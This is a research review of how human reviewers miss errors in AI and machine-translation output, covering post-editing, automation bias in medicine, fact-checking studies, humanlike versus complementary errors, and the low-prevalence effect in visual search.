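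Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin (2019), in *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections*, avoided comparing different groups by having the same 33 translation students edit output from three types of system. They divided a 385-word English text, a BBC page on how to send in news material, into three blocks. Each student edited one block translated by a neural system, one by a statistical system and one by a rule-based system, an older type that relies on dictionaries and hand-written grammar. The researchers then checked every word of the edited Finnish texts. Missed errors made up 2.2% of the unedited words in the neural output, 2.7% in the statistical and 3.3% in the rule-based. The researchers conclude that fluent neural text did not mislead their students.

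The study's counts can be used to calculate a catch rate, which the share of unedited words doesn't measure. Across all students, the neural drafts needed 1,093 corrections to individual words. The students made 992 of them properly, made 52 wrongly and missed 49, so they caught 95.5% of the errors. The catch rate was 95.0% for the statistical drafts, which needed 1,125 corrections, and 89.8% for the rule-based drafts. Some of the misses, in the rule-based drafts and elsewhere, were inconsistencies that the students had created by changing another word in the sentence.

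This result counts against the idea that neural errors are always harder to catch. But the neural system was an early one translating into a difficult language, and it needed nearly as many corrections as the statistical system. Many of its errors were not humanlike. For example, it rendered "your Twitter username" as "dressed in Twitter" and left one sentence mostly in English. Any effect of humanlike errors on review would be more likely to appear with a system that no longer makes such mistakes.

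### Professionals and subject experts

Students might miss errors that professionals would catch. Castilho and colleagues had professional translators, two or three for each language, edit German, Greek, Portuguese and Russian machine translations of 1,000 English sentences from online courses. The translators worked on statistical and neural output in mixed order, then marked the errors in it. The neural output had fewer errors in every language, but the improvement came mainly from grammar. In Greek, the statistical output had 746 errors in word order and word endings and the neural output had 515, but mistranslations rose from 459 to 483. In Russian, mistranslations rose from 385 to 404.

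The translators typed less when they edited the neural output but saved little time. On average, German sentences took 73 seconds with neural output and 75 with statistical output, while Russian sentences took a second longer with neural output. The translators said neural errors were harder to identify, whereas they had quickly spotted the statistical system's bad word order and clumsy phrasing. *Measuring cognitive effort in post-editing* (Rojo López, Vicente López and Hvelplund, 2024), which tracked the eye movements of professionals and students, likewise found no significant difference in editing time between the two types of system.

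Editing time and the translators' impressions don't show how many errors the translators missed. Castilho and colleagues' error counts don't either, because the same translators edited the text and marked the errors. A mistranslation that a translator missed both times is absent from the data. The real number of neural translation errors may therefore be higher than the published one, and the gap would be widest for the errors that look most plausible.

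Schaeffer (2022), in *The impact of translation competence on error recognition of neural MT*, gave the same sentences to 30 professionals and 30 students and found that translation competence affected how they recognised and corrected neural machine translation errors. Knowledge of the subject may be equally important. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had two groups edit French neural translations of English research abstracts. One group consisted of specialists in language technology, the subject of the abstracts, and the other of translators, linguists and translation students.

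The two groups faced almost the same number of errors in the abstracts that both edited, 353 and 358 by the researchers' annotations. The specialists left 68 of them untouched and the translators left 131, which gives catch rates of about 81% and 63%. Many of the errors concerned terminology. A French word that looks right to a translator may not be the one researchers in the field use, and only someone who knows the field will notice. The researchers had also encouraged the specialists to edit abstracts of their own publications, whose intended meaning they already knew.

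Minder and colleagues also compared three translation systems. DeepL's raw translations scored highest, but after editing, texts that started from Systran's drafts averaged 89.7 out of 100, compared with 84.5 for those that started from DeepL's. About a quarter of DeepL's errors distorted or lost content, compared with about a tenth of Systran's. Systran's errors more often involved awkward style or the wrong register. Editors may have fixed the awkward wording and overlooked the changed meanings. The annotated sample covers only 24 abstracts, so the reversal could also be due to chance.

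### Editing the translations of language models

Large language models now produce even more fluent translations. In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, Mihalache and Varela Salinas (2026) had 20 students edit ChatGPT's Spanish version of a 127-word German news item about inflation. The researchers recorded 67 errors by the model. Students corrected 37, left 23 and replaced seven with different errors. They also introduced 28 new errors by changing wording that had been correct, so the total fell only from 67 to 58.

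The errors that students left uncorrected mostly involved tense, terminology and meaning. They corrected three tense errors and overlooked nine, probably because a Spanish past tense can be grammatical in its own sentence but conflict with the date of the events in the article. These figures come from 12 of the 20 students; the other eight have no recorded instances of any kind, not even corrected errors, which is odd if their drafts resembled everyone else's. The experiment also had no less fluent version for comparison, so it cannot show whether students caught fewer errors because the text was fluent.

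Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, did make that comparison. They had GPT-5 translate a 594-word British editorial into French twice. The first prompt simply asked for a translation. The second asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure, natural French expressions and no constructions copied from English. Twelve master's students in translation, all native speakers of French, then edited one version each, with six students assigned at random to each version. Two experienced translators had already agreed on a list of the errors in both drafts, and they judged every change the students made. Averaging their two sets of judgments gives these figures per text:

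| | Plain prompt | Prompt for idiomatic French |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
| Errors the students missed | 15.3 (49%) | 17.0 (71%) |
| Errors missed or not fully corrected | 21.5 | 20.3 |
| All remaining problems, including new errors by the students | 27.3 | 22.3 |

The idiomatic draft had seven fewer errors, but students missed both a larger share and a larger number of them. In Yamada's experiment, major errors fell by two-thirds, which easily made up for a lower correction rate. Here they fell by less than a quarter, too little to offset the lower rate.

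The comparison changes if failed corrections also count, because the students who edited the plain version tried to fix more errors and often failed. They also made more changes overall and introduced more new errors. On the broadest count, the idiomatic version ended up with five fewer problems per text. But this count gives every problem equal weight, and the annotators considered some of the errors in the idiomatic draft more serious.

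One of those 24 errors was an omission. The editorial refers to a war that has horrified "European populations", but the idiomatic version says the war has deeply shocked public opinion, leaving out "European". Three of the six students did not put it back. Scourneau and De Faria Pires suggest that the phrase was so natural in French that nothing seemed to be missing. They also consider the possibility that students became less vigilant generally, because the idiomatic version left them less to rework than the plain one, which had stiff sentences throughout. If so, removing the conspicuous errors from a text could make reviewers worse at catching the plausible ones that remain, even if those are unchanged.

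These averages are rough because they come from one editorial and six students per version. By one annotator's count, individual students missed between 26% and 74% of the errors in the plain version. The experiment also varied how idiomatic the whole translation was, rather than how humanlike its errors were. But both versions used the same model, source text and type of student, so the experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of fluent wording on review than the comparisons of statistical and neural systems do.

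## An experiment with decision aids that err where people err

The two French versions of the editorial differed in both style and number of errors. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, kept the number of errors the same and varied only which items had them. Participants made predictions with advice from a computer in three tasks, about age, reoffending and dating.

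First, 305 people answered the questions without advice so that the researchers could see which ones people find hard. The researchers then made artificial decision aids for another 596 participants by flipping some of the correct answers, without training a model. The humanlike aid was wrong on questions that people tend to get wrong, the anti-humanlike aid on questions that people tend to get right, and a third aid at random. All three were equally accurate.

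Flipping works because each question has only two possible answers, so only one can be wrong. The aids therefore could not differ in how absurd or convincing their wrong answers were, and they were humanlike only in that they failed on the same items as people.

Participants rated the humanlike aid as more useful, more accurate and more predictable than the anti-humanlike one. The higher accuracy rating was mistaken but understandable. People who don't know the right answers can judge an aid mainly by how often it agrees with them, and an aid that shares their errors agrees more often.

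Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. When the advice contradicted their answer, they switched in 43% of cases with the humanlike aid and 26% with the anti-humanlike aid. But the anti-humanlike aid changed more answers overall, because it disagreed with people much more often.

### Errors that people share and errors they accept

A person can fail to correct an aid's error because she had already made the same one. The advice then confirms her answer, so she has no reason to check it again. She can also start with the right answer and change it to match the aid's.

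For wrong advice that contradicted a correct first answer, the researchers' regression implies that people gave way about 34% of the time with the humanlike aid and 12% with the anti-humanlike aid, around a baseline of 21%. (These are sums of coefficients. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* has a chart of the rates but prints no values on it.) How often people had already made the aid's error can be estimated from the aids' accuracy and how often their advice contradicted people. The answer is about 73% of the humanlike aid's errors and 9% of the anti-humanlike aid's. Assuming that nobody abandons a wrong answer after the aid has agreed with it, this is what happens to 100 errors by each aid:

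| | Humanlike aid | Anti-humanlike aid |
|---|---|---|
| The person had already made the error | 73 | 9 |
| The person was right but gives way | 9 | 11 |
| The person was right and keeps her answer | 18 | 80 |
| **Surviving errors** | **82** | **20** |

People thus caught about 18% of the humanlike aid's errors and 80% of the anti-humanlike aid's, although the two aids are equally accurate. Most of the gap comes from errors that people share with the humanlike aid. They would still have missed 76 of its 100 errors if they had resisted its wrong advice as firmly as the other aid's.

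The participants would have made 73 of those errors without the humanlike aid. It led them into only nine new ones, slightly fewer than the anti-humanlike aid did. The humanlike aid therefore does little damage when a person makes the decision and uses it for a second opinion. It is much worse when the machine does the work and the person is there to catch its mistakes, because she will approve most of them.

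### Why the complementary aid helped so little

The anti-humanlike aid is complementary, meaning it tends to be right where people are wrong, so its potential advantage is large. Suppose a person and an aid each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. If they share 22 of their 30 errors, as the estimate for the humanlike aid suggests, at least one of them is right on 78 questions. If they share only three errors, that number rises to 97.

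Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people's accuracy improved slightly more with the complementary aids, but the improvement fell far short of this potential. The example helps explain why. The person and the complementary aid disagree on 54 questions, and she is right on 27 of them. To get 97 right, she would have to switch to the aid's answer on exactly the other 27. If she switched at random, she would on average lose as many correct answers as she gained. The humanlike aid disagrees with her on only 16 questions, so she has less to gain and fewer chances to go wrong.

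### Trust in the aid or doubt about the question

The gap between 34% and 12% could come from the difficulty of the questions, even if people trusted the two aids equally. The humanlike aid errs on hard questions by design. A person who has answered a hard question correctly is probably unsure of her answer, and she might give way to wrong advice from anyone. The anti-humanlike aid errs on easy questions, where she has good reason to keep her answer. The overall switching rates of 43% and 26% have the same weakness, since the two aids contradicted people on different questions.

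This hardly matters for estimating how many errors get through, because a model that really errs where people err will also err where they are unsure. It does matter for predicting what happens next, because trust gained on one set of questions would carry over to others, but doubt about a particular question would not.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher can show people different patterns of errors and then give everyone the same new tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) did roughly this and is the closest recent test of the idea. Each of its 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. Some people saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, which is an un-humanlike pattern, and others saw it fail on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance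 to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded.

More errors lowered the bids, which averaged $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People bid $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, errors on easy diagrams did significantly lower what participants said they expected from AI. In a follow-up analysis, they also lowered bids among people who had seen five errors and rarely read or watched anything about AI.

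Earlier studies had found larger effects on what people believe. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, found that people thought a model was less accurate when it made mistakes on items described as easy. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge a machine as they would judge a person, so they take failure on an easy task as a sign of general incompetence. In their field experiment, people trusted a chatbot less and were less likely to keep using it when its errors were less humanlike.

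One difference in design may reconcile these results. Anthis and colleagues showed participants a summary of how many errors the tool had made. People who know a tool's error rate have less need to guess it from the kind of mistake they see. If that explains the results, publishing accurate error rates would remove some of the undeserved trust that humanlike mistakes produce, but it would not help people catch errors they had already made themselves.

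### The value of independent errors

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how much better two judges do together when their errors are less alike. They had 145 people and five image-recognition networks classify 4,800 distorted pictures into 16 categories, and combined the answers and confidence of two judges at a time with a statistical model. In the model, a judge gives every category a score. Let a be the average lead of the right category over the wrong ones, σ the amount of noise in the scores, and ρ the correlation between the two judges' noise. For two equally good judges, the accuracy of the pair increases with

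r = (a/σ) √(2/(1 + ρ)).

At ρ = 1, the second judge adds nothing and r is a/σ. The researchers estimated a correlation of about 0.7 between two people, which makes r about 8% higher than for one person alone, and about 0.4 between a person and a network, which makes it about 20% higher. A person could therefore do better when paired with a network than with another person, even if the network is somewhat less accurate.

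The mixed pair beat both two people and two networks only when the person and the network were similarly accurate. If one judge is much better than the other, a higher correlation can even help, because the model can use the weaker judge's scores to estimate some of the noise in the stronger judge's scores and subtract it. A person weighing advice is unlikely to make this correction.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that good advice should be accurate and "as independent as possible from human judgment". A penalty on un-humanlike errors would produce the opposite. But Steyvers and colleagues combined the judgments with a statistical model, which had learned from pictures with known answers how much to rely on each judge. In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants had to combine the judgments themselves, and they did it badly.

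*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) traces part of the difficulty to correlation neglect, the mistake of treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence. Any overlap between a person's knowledge and the AI's makes the AI's advice less valuable to an ideal decision-maker, but a real one may take the agreement as confirmation. If a person and an AI are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they are right 84% of the time when they agree. If they always err on the same questions, that figure stays at 70%. Someone who assumes independence will therefore be overconfident when she and the AI make the same error.

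An independent aid is also useless if people ignore it. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) cites the 2022 experiment and models this trade-off. In the model, a person who feels confident follows her own judgment. When she is unsure, she follows the AI with a probability equal to the share of her confident answers that it agrees with. Suppose she is right on 80% of the questions about which she is confident. A perfect AI will contradict her on the other 20%, so she will follow it on only 80% of the questions about which she is unsure. If the AI instead copied all her confident answers, including the wrong ones, she would follow it whenever she was unsure.

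Amin and colleagues propose using two models, one that agrees with the person where she is likely to be confident and one that complements her where she is not. Their tests used real data about people's accuracy and confidence, with the model of human behaviour in place of live participants. The approach raised the accuracy of final decisions by up to 9% compared with a standard AI. This result depends on the assumption that confident people never change their minds, so that endorsing a confident mistake doesn't make the final decision worse. In reality, a contradiction might sometimes make a confident person check her answer, and the proposed system would withhold it.

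### Where real models' errors fall

No real system is as extreme as the anti-humanlike aid, which gets the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong. Real models also give explanations and use fluent wording, which the experiment's flipped labels lack. The errors of real models have tended to overlap with people's, though less than the humanlike aid's do.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe actions by an AI. They took the most common answer among three people as the human verdict. Without help, these committees were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. If their errors had been independent of Sonnet's, the committees would also have been right on about 62.5% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. They were right on 36.7%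 of those items and so failed on 63%. That failure rate is closer to the estimate for the humanlike aid (73%) than to the one for the anti-humanlike aid (9%), although the tasks differ and the researchers selected datasets on which both people and models make mistakes.

Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Google's Gemini's, so there was still much to gain from combining human and model answers. Picking the correct answer whenever either source had it would have raised accuracy to 78%. Automatic rules for choosing between the two answers captured almost none of this gain. Across 260 combinations of datasets and methods, they averaged 0.3 percentage points worse than the better source alone.

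People who saw the model's suggestions made errors more like the model's. In one condition, participants saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. The committees' overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but it fell to 20.6% on the items Sonnet had got wrong. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not establish cause. They also looked at cases in which Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another on the list was right. In those cases, on a set of tasks about lying by AI models, people who picked a listed answer chose the correct one only 11% of the time, far less often than chance. The candidates appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, so people were not simply following its ranking. They may have been drawn to the same wrong answers as Sonnet for much the same reasons.

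The participants in the 2022 experiment were lay people, and experts might share fewer of a machine's errors. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this, because its ten datasets include diagnoses by dermatologists and by doctors experienced in colonoscopy. People who had answered correctly and then saw wrong advice from the AI kept their answer 80% of the time. They gave way in the other 20% of cases, close to the baseline of 21% in the 2022 experiment.

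Berger and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, broke the tie between a person who was right and an AI that was wrong. The second person would side with the correct answer in only 47% of cases, and would make the same mistake as the AI in the rest. This tendency was present in every dataset, including the medical ones. The result also suggests that reviewers are better protected if they commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Many reviewers of AI output never do, because they read the output first.

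Making a model's errors less like people's is harder than flipping labels. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated in forecasting tasks. The researchers tried prompts that told a model to correct for human errors, to take a contrarian line or to rely on different information. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. They suggest that developers will need to train models to err differently from people.

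The results of one hiring experiment are somewhat encouraging. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) compared several algorithms, each with about 240 participants who made 25 hiring decisions apiece. People who received recommendations designed to complement their own judgment did best. They decided correctly 81.6% of the time, compared with 78.1% across the whole experiment.

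Berger and colleagues studied a tie-breaking method, which is another way to use independent judgments and needs no change to the model. A person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. But it let through a larger share of the AI's errors. On the cases the AI got wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate than giving advice, because the second person so often made the same mistake as the AI. The method was more accurate overall only because the AI was right 77% of the time and the second person usually sided with it in those cases.

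## Planted-error studies of what reviewers miss

A researcher can't tell how many errors reviewers miss without knowing how many there were. People who mark the errors in a text they have just edited, as some of the translators did, will miss some of the same errors again. Researchers can avoid this by planting a known number of wrong outputs among the right ones and counting how many the reviewers reject. Much of this work comes from medicine.

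### Wrong advice to doctors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in software that advises doctors, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026). *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a doctor follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a doctor fails to act because the system did not prompt her. Heavy workloads, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system make the bias more likely.

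In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, the standard classification for findings in breast images. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

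| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column may slightly understate the catch rate, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong category also counts as incorrect. The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so it does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms without suggestions, though they would surely have got some wrong. Still, the three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, and experience made a large difference only when they were wrong. So a hospital that measured its radiologists' accuracy while they used a reliable system would not learn which of them would be accurate without it.

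*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with a control group, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. They put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

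These scores average over all six cases, so they dilute the effect of the errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the whole 14.4-point difference came from the other three, and physicians in the flawed-advice group put the correct diagnosis first in only about 62% of those. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the figure for those who read the flawed advice was probably closer to half. Even that is better than the radiologists' result, but the tasks are very different, and the physicians could ignore the advice. Part of the difference between the groups also arose because the control group was given good advice on all six cases and the other group on only three.

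A study must include people working unaided for comparison to show that wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below baseline. The paper also cites evidence that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify, and plausible mistakes are harder to verify.

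People do not seem to notice when AI makes their judgment worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they could tell that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether it had helped.

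The mammography experiment and the Pakistani trial both measured the effects of wrong advice, but neither compared plausible errors with obvious ones. Many people worry that fluent, confident text makes automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

### How fact-checkers caught wrong explanations

A fact-checking experiment comes closer to the comparison, although its errors were ChatGPT's own, not planted. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, with one of five kinds of help. ChatGPT's explanations reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims, and the researchers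 compared how participants did on those claims and on the other 22%.

| What participants saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Each claim was either true or false, so anyone who judged a claim correctly when ChatGPT was wrong had rejected ChatGPT's verdict. People who saw only the explanation therefore caught 35% of ChatGPT's errors, fewer than the 50% expected from random guessing. This figure is rough because it is based on only about 70 judgments, from 16 people who each saw about four wrong explanations. People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they rarely became suspicious.

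Si and colleagues also asked participants how they had reached their decisions. In 40.7% of the cases where people correctly overruled an explanation, they had noticed that it contradicted itself. One claim held that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then explained that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A participant remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. By contrast, when the researchers asked ChatGPT to defend a false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager, it repeated that he was third, though he is fifth. The explanation contained no sign of the mistake, and it misled some participants.

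Of every 100 errors, readers caught 35, about 14 of them because ChatGPT's explanation contradicted itself. If ChatGPT had reached the same wrong verdicts with consistent explanations, and the readers who relied on the contradictions had found no other clue, the catch rate would have been about 21%. This is a lower limit, because some of those readers would have guessed correctly anyway. It also relies on people's own accounts of their reasoning, and Si and colleagues did not compare catch rates for explanations with and without contradictions. Still, it suggests that a good part of the readers' success depended on a flaw that better training would probably remove.

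The experiment used GPT-3.5, and a stronger model would also make fewer errors. If a model makes 22 errors per 100 claims and readers catch 35% of them, about 14 go uncaught. If readers catch only 21%, about 14 go uncaught when the model makes 18 errors per 100 claims. So a model that stopped contradicting itself would need to be only a little more accurate to leave readers no worse off.

Reviewers can also catch more errors and still make worse decisions overall. People who saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides caught 56% of the errors but also rejected more of its correct verdicts. Weighted by how often ChatGPT was right, the figures in the table imply that these people misjudged about 31 of every 100 claims, compared with 24 for people who saw a single explanation. People who read the Wikipedia passages were about as accurate overall as those who saw a single explanation and caught many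 more of the errors, but they took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one.

### Planted scores for teaching videos

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied an AI system of the same name that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on aspects such as factual accuracy and pacing. They planted errors of different sizes by changing some of its scores by at least two points. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten aspects without help. They then saw the system's score and reasons for each rating, recorded from 1 to 5 how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers warned participants that the system could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

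The analysis compared 26 planted errors with 80 scores that EduPanel had got right or nearly right. Average agreement was 2.73 for the planted errors and 3.85 for the correct scores. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection, participants caught 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the correct scores (false alarms).

Both percentages depend on which ratings count as a rejection. If a rating of 3 also counted, both the catch rate and the false alarm rate would rise. The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't depend on a single cutoff. The curve plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate at every possible cutoff, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen planted error gets a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct output, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means a reviewer can't tell errors from correct outputs, while 1 means the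 reviewer separates them perfectly. EduPanel's AUC was 0.77.

The AUC of 0.77 and the catch rate of 44% describe the same ratings. Counting only whether participants rejected each score would lower the AUC to 0.67. The rest comes from finer differences, such as giving a planted error a 3 and a correct score a 4 or 5. Participants evidently had doubts about some planted errors that they did not reject. A company that asks reviewers only to approve or reject an output will lose this information.

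Larger errors were easier to catch. Participants rejected 29% of the planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing subtle errors with obvious ones, and the result is in the expected direction. The percentages are rough because there were only 26 errors across the three sizes. A bigger error on a five-point scale is also more serious, so the errors participants missed most often here were the least harmful. That need not be true of plausible mistakes in general, since an invented legal citation can look real and still ruin a case.

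Dong and colleagues kept a planted error only if a viewer could verify it from the video itself, without specialist knowledge. This rule is fair to the participants but probably makes the catch rate too optimistic. One video, on cell division, contained an unplanted error of a kind the rule would have excluded. The narration said that DNA is copied in prophase I, but copying happens before division begins. EduPanel caught the error, but all 12 participants accepted the claim as essentially correct when they rated the video alone, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

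The errors that participants missed had little effect on their own scores. They revised 21% of their ratings after seeing a planted error, and only 17% of those revisions moved towards the planted score. This fits the earlier suggestion that committing to an answer first protects reviewers.

### Whether rarer errors are easier to miss

Errors were common in all of these experiments. They affected 30% of the suggestions in the main set of mammograms, half of the cases for the misled physicians, 22% of ChatGPT's verdicts and 28% of EduPanel's scores, including planted ones that the researchers later excluded. Most people who check a good AI system see far fewer errors. People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

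Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the low-prevalence effect in 2005 with an artificial airport baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports that people also tend to stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Others have since found the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

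The EduPanel figures can show why a sensible person might behave this way. With a catch rate of 44% and a false alarm rate of 10%, a reviewer who checks 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, will catch about nine errors and raise 98 false alarms. After a while she is likely to demand stronger evidence before she objects to anything.

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such decisions, separates this change of standards from a loss of ability. It assumes that every output gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion, on average more for wrong outputs than for right ones, and that she rejects an output when her suspicion passes a threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong outputs, her sensitivity, or ability to tell them apart, is

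d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The EduPanel participants' d′ comes to about 1.13. If they had raised their threshold until only 5% of correct scores set off a false alarm, their catch rate would have fallen from 44% to about 30%, although they would have been just as good at telling right scores from wrong ones.

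*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared searches where targets appeared on 1% to 30% of trials with searches where they appeared on 40% to 60%. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting a target rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large shift, while their sensitivity did not change significantly. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

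Removing conspicuous errors could therefore make reviewers worse at catching the rest. In the earlier example, removing all 60 conspicuous errors reduced surviving errors from 23 to 20, assuming reviewers still caught half of the 40 plausible ones. If reviewers raised their thresholds because errors had become rarer, and caught less than 42.5% of the plausible ones, more than 23 errors would survive. In the signal detection model, raising the threshold by only about a fifth of a standard deviation of suspicion would lower the catch rate to 42.5%.

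Trust could have a similar effect, since people tend to think less of a machine that fails at easy tasks. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that looked for people in images. Ratings averaged about 95 when the AI missed nobody. Among the misses that the researchers classed as plausible, ratings averaged 70 to 73 when the missed person was harder to see and 56 when the person was easy to see. The experiment didn't measure how often people caught errors, but people will probably trust a system more once it stops making conspicuous ones, which makes automation bias more likely.

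Adding reviewers helps less when errors are rare, because rarity affects all reviewers in the same way. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelled images in which the target was either rare or common, and the researchers pooled several people's judgments of each image. Pooling usually reduced both misses and false alarms, but it didn't reduce misses when only 10% of images contained a target, because in one version of the task individuals already missed more than half of the targets. At that rate, a majority vote makes misses more common. If seven people each miss a target 55% of the time, and their misses are independent, the majority will miss it 61% of the time.

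### Evidence that reviewers may not become less vigilant

The prevalence effect depends partly on whether people get feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift in threshold when researchers told participants after every trial whether they had been right. Such feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells. Both groups raised their thresholds when such cells were rare and they received feedback. Caruso and colleagues report that neither group changed significantly without it. Reviewers of AI output seldom learn immediately what they have missed, so laboratory studies with constant feedback probably exaggerate the effect on them.

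Rarity can even have the opposite effect. When people sort items into categories without feedback, they sometimes widen a category as clear examples of it become rarer, an effect called prevalence-induced concept change. In *Hip fracture or not*, novices judging X-rays were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts showed the usual prevalence effect. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found that people who saw fewer clear cases began to count milder symptoms as mental illness, though the effects were small. Similarly, a reviewer who no longer sees garbled sentences might start to question claims she used to let pass. She would catch more borderline errors and raise more false alarms, but she would still miss mistakes that aroused no suspicion.

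The drop in errors may also be too small to matter much. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues analysed compared targets on about half of trials with targets on 2% to 5%. They found that the threshold shifted in rough proportion to the difference in percentage points. If the 100 errors in the example came from 1,000 outputs, removing the conspicuous ones would reduce the share of wrong outputs from 10% to 4%. If the relationship held outside the range they studied, this six-point drop would shift the threshold by about 0.3 standard deviations instead of 1.8. These standard deviations measure variation among people or in their differences, not variation in suspicion, so the figure can't be converted directly into missed errors.

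*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for the prevalence effect. One remedy, adding common targets, did not help people find more of the rare ones. The only remedy that worked was interrupting the search with short bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants received feedback, and this also increased false alarms. If adding easy, common targets does not help people find rare ones, removing the common ones may do little harm.

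*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* suggests a reason. When participants looked for several kinds of target at once, they missed each kind more often the rarer it was. Their vigilance for each kind seems to have depended on how often they saw that kind rather than on how often they saw any target. A reviewer who thinks of crashes and invented facts as separate problems might therefore keep looking for invented facts just as carefully after the crashes stop, while one who thinks of both as signs that the system is unreliable might relax.

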